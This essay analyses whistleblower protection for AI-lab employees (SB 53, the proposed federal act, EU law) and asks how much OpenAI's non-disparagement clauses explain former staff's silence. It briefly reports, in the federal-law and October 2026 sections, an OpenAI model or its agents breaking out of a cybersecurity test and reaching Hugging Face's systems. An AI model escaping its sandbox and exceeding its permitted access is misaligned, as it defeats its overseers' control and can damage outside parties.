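California's governor signed SB 53, the state's law on advanced AI, on 29 September 2025. It applies to developers that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it.

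Any employee of these companies may report a suspected violation of SB 53 to the government. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes this as the law's main success, because the law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a company announces that its model can't help anyone make a biological weapon, and an employee has good reason to think the announcement is false, she can now report it to the state's Attorney General without having to find another law the company has broken.

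A smaller group, called covered employees, may also report dangers even when no law has been broken. They are responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", and it is unclear how many people that includes. The theft of a model can be a critical safety incident, so the group might include everyone who works on information security, but a court could limit it to a few members of the safety team.

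For a danger to qualify, a covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe that a model could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must also happen in one of three ways: the model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control. A risk of several hundred deaths in separate accidents doesn't qualify, and neither does a cyberattack that a person directs, however large. New York's general whistleblower law, by comparison, can protect a report about significant harm to one person.

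SB 53 does not protect contractors, though an earlier version did, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. AI companies often hire contractors to look for dangerous behaviour in their models. The law does not protect outside testing organisations either. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* argues that these organisations are best placed to oversee models because they don't face the same conflicts of interest as staff.

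San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reports that several early supporters regretted these limits. The article slightly overstates the limits when it describes the law as protecting people only after an injury or before a catastrophe, since any employee can report a breach of the law's transparency rules. But it is right in its main complaint that many of the insiders who have spoken publicly about AI safety would have had no protection under SB 53.

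The law bars a developer from making or enforcing a contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected report, so a non-disparagement clause can't block a report to the Attorney General about a catastrophic risk. The clause still applies to everything else, and the signer gains no right to tell the public that it exists. The Labor Commissioner can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliation, which is 0.002 per cent of the revenue a company needs to count as large. An employee's own lawsuit is a more serious deterrent, because she can seek damages and a court order, and the company may have to prove that it had a legitimate reason for its actions.

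### The proposed federal law

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, with support from both parties. It would protect current and former employees who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, even if nothing illegal has happened. Federal employees have had similar protection for decades, and courts have not required them to show that a catastrophe was likely.

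*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) illustrates the difference with a recent incident in which an OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An employee who foresaw this and warned a government agency might have had no protection under existing law, because it was unclear whether OpenAI was breaking the law. Under the bill, she would only need to reasonably believe that the danger was substantial and specific.

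The bill also makes contractual waivers of its protections unenforceable. Bullock and Arnold wrote that this "clearly resolves the NDA issue", and it would for reports to the government, since a former employee would no longer need to guess whether a court would side with her. But the provision protects only the rights the bill creates, which don't include speaking to the media or watchdog groups. A company could still enforce a secret non-disparagement clause against someone who gave an interview.

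The bill had not become law by August 2026. In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical text, extended to cover contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. A broader draft, the Great American AI Act, also contains whistleblower provisions. Until Congress enacts one of these texts, American AI workers have to rely on state law and on federal rules written for other purposes.

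### European whistleblower law

The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive covers more people than SB 53 does. It includes contractors, former workers, job applicants and shareholders. It also protects relatives who might suffer retaliation at work. The Institute for Law & AI thinks this protection would be valuable in the Bay Area, where both members of a couple often work in AI. The EU's AI Act applies the directive to reports of breaches of the Act, and set 2 August 2026 as the starting date.

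The directive protects someone who makes a problem public, for example through the press, if she has already reported it to the authorities and they have not acted in time, or if she reasonably believes that there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public. It also protects her if reporting to the authorities would probably lead to retaliation or achieve nothing. A confidentiality agreement can't make her liable for a disclosure that she reasonably believes is necessary to reveal a breach. A self-concealing clause therefore can't block a protected report, although she would have no general right to announce that she had signed one.

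The report still has to concern a breach, but the AI Act makes that easier to show. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce the serious risks those models pose. An inadequate safety plan could breach that duty, whereas SB 53 mostly requires a company to publish a plan and follow it. This may not help someone who lived and worked in California. Each EU country applies the directive through its own employment law, and it is doubtful how far those laws reach a contract signed in San Francisco.

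### One opinion and three listeners

Suppose Nadia worked on safety at a large AI lab in San Francisco until last spring and managed nobody. She signed a release like OpenAI's, and the lab has never withdrawn it. She thinks the lab's published safety plan is inadequate because it allows the company to release a model before outside testers finish their work. All her reasons come from public documents, so only the non-disparagement clause stops her from explaining them.

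She could safely tell a regulator, mainly because the release allows it. The statutes help her less. SB 53 requires the lab to have a plan and follow it, so a weak plan that the lab follows faithfully may be legal. She could argue that the plan's weakness creates a catastrophic danger, but she would need evidence, and it is unclear whether the law's protection for covered employees extends to former employees.

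If she gives the same opinion to a journalist, none of the American whistleblower laws protects her. She would have to rely on the arguments about consideration and unfairness, and might have to make them to an arbitrator. She has no more legal protection if she privately tells an outside safety group. In October 2026, after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Charlie Bullock wrote that California protects whistleblowers who go to the government or speak up inside the company, but not those who tell private third parties or the press (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*).

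| Law | Regulator | Journalist | Outside safety group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 21F-17 | Protected if she reports a possible securities violation to the SEC | No | No |
| California's general whistleblower law | Protected if she reasonably believes the lab broke a law | No | No |
| SB 53's rule on catastrophic risk | Protected if she counts as a covered employee and the danger is large enough | No | No |
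| Proposed federal Act | Protected if the danger is substantial and specific | No | No |
| EU directive, if it applies to her | Protected if she reports a breach | Protected in limited circumstances | Unclear if she speaks privately |

McLaren Macomb doesn't fit in the table because it concerns the wording of the agreement, not the listener. Since Nadia was not a supervisor, she had six months to ask the labour board to find the clause unlawful. The Silenced No More Act would let her speak to any of the three, but only about conduct she reasonably believed was unlawful.

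Bullock thought that disclosures to outside safety groups probably shouldn't have legal protection. There is good reason for that view when the information is confidential. An outside group may have poor security or ties to a competitor, and an employee with a grudge could claim to be warning the public while giving away valuable research. Unlike regulators, most private groups have no legal duty to protect what they receive.

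That reason doesn't apply to Nadia, who would reveal nothing confidential, since the lab's competitors can already read its safety plan. She would add her judgement, which the public may need more than a regulator with its own experts does. It makes sense to limit who may hear a trade secret, but applying the same limits to an opinion protects only the company's reputation.

The laws also protect her more if she makes a more serious accusation. If she reasonably believes that the plan is illegal, California law lets her tell the government, and the Silenced No More Act may let her tell a newspaper. If she believes only that it is unwise, she has much less protection, even though that claim is more modest and may be more accurate. Whistleblower laws exist to expose wrongdoing and, in some cases, serious danger, but a non-disparagement clause also covers the professional opinion that a lawful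 decision was a bad one.

The federal Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 voids terms in standard-form contracts that stop customers from posting honest reviews of a company's products or conduct. OpenAI therefore can't use its terms of service to stop a ChatGPT subscriber from writing that its safety plan is inadequate. However, the Act expressly excludes contracts between employers and their employees.

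## How much of the silence the clauses explain

In May 2024 OpenAI released most of its former staff from their non-disparagement clause. If the clause had been the main thing keeping them quiet, many of them should soon have started speaking out. Who spoke and what they said can help test this, but only roughly, because the release emails went out six days after Piper's first story, so former staff gained permission to speak and an eager audience at almost the same time.

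### The "right to warn" letter

Jacob Hilton wrote about his agreement the day after the emails. Eleven days later he signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Four other former OpenAI employees signed by name: Kokotajlo, Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler. So did Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who worked there and had previously worked at Anthropic. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

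Only one of the four requests in the open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" dealt with non-disparagement and equity. The signatories also wanted an anonymous way to take concerns to a company's board, to regulators and to an independent expert body. They asked companies to let staff discuss risks in public as long as they protected trade secrets, and not to retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other routes had failed. They wrote that "broad confidentiality agreements block us from voicing our concerns". OpenAI had lifted most of the non-disparagement promises 12 days before the letter but had left the confidentiality agreements in force.

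Saunders matched each request to a kind of information in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*. He pointed out that a confidentiality agreement can cover far more than trade secrets, including internal conversations that would be useless to a competitor. In his example, people at a company openly tell each other that they don't care whether its AI makes fair decisions. An employee couldn't repeat this outside the company, even though it reveals nothing about how the technology works.

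The whistleblowers' letter disappointed readers who hoped for revelations. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) noted that Kokotajlo made only one specific complaint in The New York Times' story about the letter. He said some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Platformer suggested that the signatories' agreements might explain why the charges seemed so thin.

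Kokotajlo's case suggests that agreements other than the non-disparagement clause also kept former employees from giving details. He had never signed the clause and was free to call OpenAI reckless, which he did, but he offered few examples. He may not have had many. But by September Saunders was telling a Senate subcommittee about specific security holes, so at least one of the people who signed the letter had more to say than it contained.

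OpenAI responded that it agreed on the need for rigorous debate. It also pointed to an anonymous "integrity hotline", according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). A hotline may help an employee get a problem fixed, but the public doesn't hear what callers say.

### Permission or publicity

At least seven of the thirteen signatories had not been freed by OpenAI's emails. Four still worked at OpenAI and had not yet been asked to sign its exit papers. Kokotajlo had refused to sign those papers, Kumar had worked at Google DeepMind, and Nanda's secret agreement was with Anthropic. Nanda was probably still bound by that agreement when he signed the letter, since Anthropic did not publicly tell people with such agreements that they could mention them until July. If so, he could ask every company to give up non-disparagement clauses but couldn't say that he was under one himself.

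According to AIWI, the group grew out of conversations that began with Kokotajlo's public account of his refusal. The letter would therefore probably have appeared even if OpenAI had released nobody from the non-disparagement clause, though perhaps without Hilton's name on it. The release may also have encouraged current staff a little, because OpenAI had promised to drop the clause from its standard exit papers.

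Two former OpenAI employees signed anonymously, perhaps because they were among the few still bound or because they feared something else. The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI* quotes a post in which Hilton credited OpenAI for the change but added that employees "may still fear other forms of retaliation", such as dismissal or a lawsuit. Saunders pointed out that OpenAI had not yet clarified whether it would bar critics from ever selling their equity. What people said in the first weeks after the release is therefore poor evidence of what they would say if speaking carried no risk.

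Publicity also gave former employees more places to speak. Warren and Trahan, two members of Congress, wrote to Altman about AI safety and cited the Times' story on the insiders. Senator Schatz's office wrote to ask OpenAI to describe its non-retaliation policies, and cited Piper's second story. Saunders testified that September, and twelve former employees tried to file their brief in Musk's lawsuit in 2025. Permission to speak also mattered, because anyone still bound by the old clause would have run a serious risk by joining a filing that included Markov's claim that Altman had lied.

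Even so, few people spoke. At most 14 former OpenAI employees put their names to the letter or the brief, less than 3 per cent of the 500 or more who had left. Others gave interviews or wrote posts, but unless this count misses a great many people, those who spoke were still a small minority. That August, Fortune (2024) reported that many of OpenAI's safety researchers had left, and it was Kokotajlo who offered a view of their motives. He couldn't speak for all of them, but he suspected that they, like him, thought OpenAI was "fairly close" to AGI and not ready for it.

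The release does not help explain Ilya Sutskever's silence, which had caused the most speculation. According to Piper, his non-disparagement agreement was mutual, so OpenAI did not release him from it.

### What signers said the clause did

Beth Barnes, who had signed the release, thought other things did more than the clauses to keep people quiet. In her comment under *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, she wrote that many researchers and lab employees, herself included, had felt unable to share their criticisms honestly with more than a few trusted people. She listed what she considered the biggest reasons.

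She first pointed to confidentiality agreements, which already forbid any criticism based on what someone saw inside a lab. The non-disparagement clause therefore matters only when the criticism rests on public information. She then pointed to the labs' informal power. A lab can be less keen to collaborate with a critic, enforce its confidentiality rules more strictly against them, make life harder for their friends who still work there, or lie to other employees about what the critic did. She also thought many people preferred to be researchers or neutral experts rather than campaigners.

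Hilton doubted that the clause had much affected the official work of former staff in policy and evaluation jobs, but he still called it "highly inappropriate" for OpenAI to have issued the agreements so widely. He objected to the aggressive tactics and the secrecy, especially given the technology OpenAI was building, and thought the agreements did more damage when the signer was prominent and credible. A company can be wrong to demand such a promise even if the promise rarely changes what people say at work. But Hilton's own case suggests that the clause had some effect, since he wrote publicly about his agreement only after the release emails went out.

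Their accounts may not be typical. Barnes was writing from memory, and she had some reason to play down the effect because METR depends on labs' cooperation. She had also assumed that the clause did not cover reasonable criticism, and someone who read it more literally would have had more to fear. The people most frightened by the clause are the least likely to describe its effect under their own names. Some accounts could also overstate the effect, because a former employee who regrets staying silent may find it comforting to blame a contract.

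### Evidence from employer reviews

Economists have better data on other industries. Sockin and colleagues studied what happened when California, New Jersey and Illinois stopped employers from using NDAs to hide unlawful conduct at work. The three laws took effect between January 2019 and January 2020. The researchers count non-disparagement clauses as part of broad NDAs because companies often combine the two.

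The economists compared Glassdoor reviews from before and after each law, both in the states that passed the laws and in states whose laws had not changed. They also checked whether reviews changed more in industries where NDAs were more common. A recession in California might lower ratings there, but there is no obvious reason it would lower them most in those industries.

In an industry with average use of NDAs, ratings fell by about 5 per cent, which would take an employer from 3.5 stars to about 3.3. The section on an employer's faults grew 8 per cent longer, and descriptions of harassment and bullying rose by 22 per cent. Reviewers also became 20 per cent less likely to hide details about themselves, such as their job title, which suggests they were less afraid of retaliation. The published version, *Nondisclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (2026), has similar results.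 The Upjohn Institute's summary lists a fall of about 6 per cent in ratings, a rise of 24 per cent in mentions of harassment, and no change in the length of the section on an employer's good points, so workers had apparently been holding back criticism in particular.

A fall in ratings could also mean that workplaces had become worse. Sockin and colleagues think this unlikely, because employers who can no longer hide misconduct have more reason to prevent it. In their early draft, deHaan and colleagues found that working conditions improved after such laws, which supports this view.

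The study also tried to separate the effect of the laws from the effect of publicity. News coverage of NDAs peaked just before and during the passage of the laws, and the economists attribute 20 to 30 per cent of the effect on ratings and concealment to that coverage. The scandal over the film producer Harvey Weinstein had a similar effect more than a year earlier, but that effect faded. For ordinary workers, the news seems to have mattered less than the change in the law. Publicity may have mattered much more at OpenAI, because the news was about the company itself and reached nearly everyone who had worked there.

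Cheng and colleagues (2025), cited in *Building Human Capital*, found that restrictions on NDAs led to a substantial increase in government workplace safety inspections prompted by whistleblowers. Whistleblower reports are closer than star ratings to the kind of warning a safety researcher might give. But a claim that a lab is not ready for its next model is much harder to check than a report of a missing guard rail.

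These percentages are hard to apply to a few hundred AI researchers. The state laws protected only talk about unlawful conduct, and the average worker was not risking millions of dollars in equity. Both differences suggest that OpenAI's release should have had a larger effect than the laws did. However, Glassdoor reviewers can stay anonymous, while a researcher who criticises a particular safety decision may be one of only five people who could have written the criticism.

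The numbers are also too small to test. If five former employees of a lab would normally criticise it in public each year, a rise of 22 per cent adds about one person. Nobody could distinguish an increase that small from chance or from the effect of a newspaper story.

### The dismissals of October 2026

Two events in autumn 2026 show how much pressures other than the clauses can matter. On 1 October The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang from its safety staff. A spokesperson said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). They had reportedly shared information with an outside AI safety organisation. Nolan relayed a Bloomberg report that some of it concerned the architecture of OpenAI's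 infrastructure, which a company has good security reasons to protect.

A week later the three published a four-page letter and gave their own accounts. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reported Korbak's claim that OpenAI had told him, though not in writing, that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the company had accused her of opening an executive's email. She replied that OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and she had asked IT to remove it when she no longer needed it.

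Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep advanced models open to monitoring. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that, according to the letter, he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believed OpenAI had fired all three researchers for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

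OpenAI answered that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct and several clear violations of its rules on information, but gave no details. Outsiders can't tell who is right. Wang's account doesn't establish whether she was still entitled to read the email, and Korbak could have broken a rule while doing his job.

Exit terms seem to have played no part. The two sides disagree about how the three handled information while they worked at OpenAI, and all three were publicly criticising the company about a week after the dismissals became known. A non-disparagement clause would have mattered only if they had signed one when they left.

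The three dismissed employees wrote that their former colleagues were now "afraid to speak". The three were hardly neutral, and nobody has published a survey of OpenAI's staff. But the dismissals could discourage people from speaking even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct. An employee who deals with METR doesn't know exactly what Korbak did wrong, so the safest course is to tell METR less than the rules allow. OpenAI may have good legal reasons for not publishing details, but its staff still have to guess what they may say, much as they would under a vague non-disparagement clause.

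Earlier, in April 2024, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, officially for leaking information, mainly a memo he had shared with outside researchers. He had also sent the board a memo warning that the company needed better protection against espionage. By his account, which *OpenAI #8* relays, he received an official warning for this, and OpenAI later told him that the security memo was why it was dismissing him instead of warning him again. If that is true, the company punished him for reporting a risk to the board that oversees it, and no change to its exit papers would have prevented that.

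### The "Anthropic whistleblower"

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and published a letter warning about the race to build more powerful AI. The letter drew more than 100 million views on X within days, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026). He wrote that those building AI "earnestly believe it could kill us all". Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman (2026) reported in *'Gambling with our lives'* that a senior colleague publicly agreed.

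Coxon was due to testify before the New York City Council on 5 October, when the council was considering a set of AI safety bills, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). He is almost certainly the "Anthropic whistleblower" in a video about testimony that accompanied CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). He warned that AI could become too powerful for people to control. This warning did not concern exit agreements, and he could give it without revealing a trade secret.

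A confidentiality agreement would have left Coxon free to give this opinion, but a strict non-disparagement clause like OpenAI's could have stopped him. Barnes's point that confidentiality blocks most criticism therefore matters less for people whose main message is a general judgement, and such a judgement can evidently attract a huge audience. The public support Coxon received from his colleague also shows that labs' informal power doesn't keep everyone quiet.

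### A main cause or a minor one?

Whether the clause was a main cause of the silence depends partly on what we are trying to explain. Suppose 500 people have left a lab that makes everyone sign a secret non-disparagement clause. The numbers below are invented, but chosen to match Barnes's view that the clause played a small role.

| What the leavers think and do | Number |
|---|---|
| Have no serious criticism | 400 |
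| Have a criticism that depends on confidential information, and stay silent | 60 |
| Could criticise from public facts, but would stay silent even without the clause | 30 |
| Would criticise, but stay silent because of the clause | 9 |
| Criticise despite the clause | 1 |

The clause accounts for the silence of only 9 of the 499 people who say nothing, or less than 2 per cent. Even among the 99 of them who have a criticism, it accounts for about 9 per cent. It is therefore a minor cause of a typical leaver's silence. But it is the main reason there is so little public criticism, because without it the public would hear from ten critics instead of one.

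The clause would also matter more if the lab relaxed its other rules. Suppose the lab let people disclose confidential information about risks, and a quarter of the 60 then wanted to speak, the same share as among the 40 who could rely on public facts. Without the clause, 25 people would speak, but only two or three would if the clause remained and still stopped nine in ten. The modest response to OpenAI's release in 2024 therefore doesn't prove that the clause was weak, since confidentiality agreements still stopped many of the same people from speaking.

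Most people who left OpenAI stayed quiet even after the company released them from their non-disparagement clauses, which suggests that the clauses had not been the main reason for most of them. The number of public critics did rise from very few, and at least one former employee, Hilton, spoke almost as soon as he could. The evidence can't establish how many people the clauses kept quiet, and it is unknown how much of the rise came from the release and how much from the publicity.

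The clause's secrecy may have done great harm even if the clause silenced few people, but it could mislead outsiders about the lab only if the clause silenced someone. If the clause had changed nobody's behaviour, outsiders who didn't know about it would have been right to ignore it when they interpreted the silence. They would still have been too reassured, but because they underestimated confidentiality agreements and informal pressure, which were not secret. Silencing a few people could be enough to mislead outsiders, because one critic among 500 leavers is easy to dismiss as a person with a grudge, while ten are much harder to dismiss.

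Secrecy also helped keep the clause in place, because few people knew there was anything to object to. OpenAI gave up most of the non-disparagement promises within a week of Piper's first story. The harm from this secrecy does not depend on how many signers had something critical to say.

Now that the clause is public, outsiders can make the opposite mistake and blame it for all the earlier silence. They might then expect released staff to speak up about any problem, and take their silence as a sign that nothing is wrong. In the example, dropping the clause would free nine people to speak, but 90 others with serious criticisms would still say nothing.
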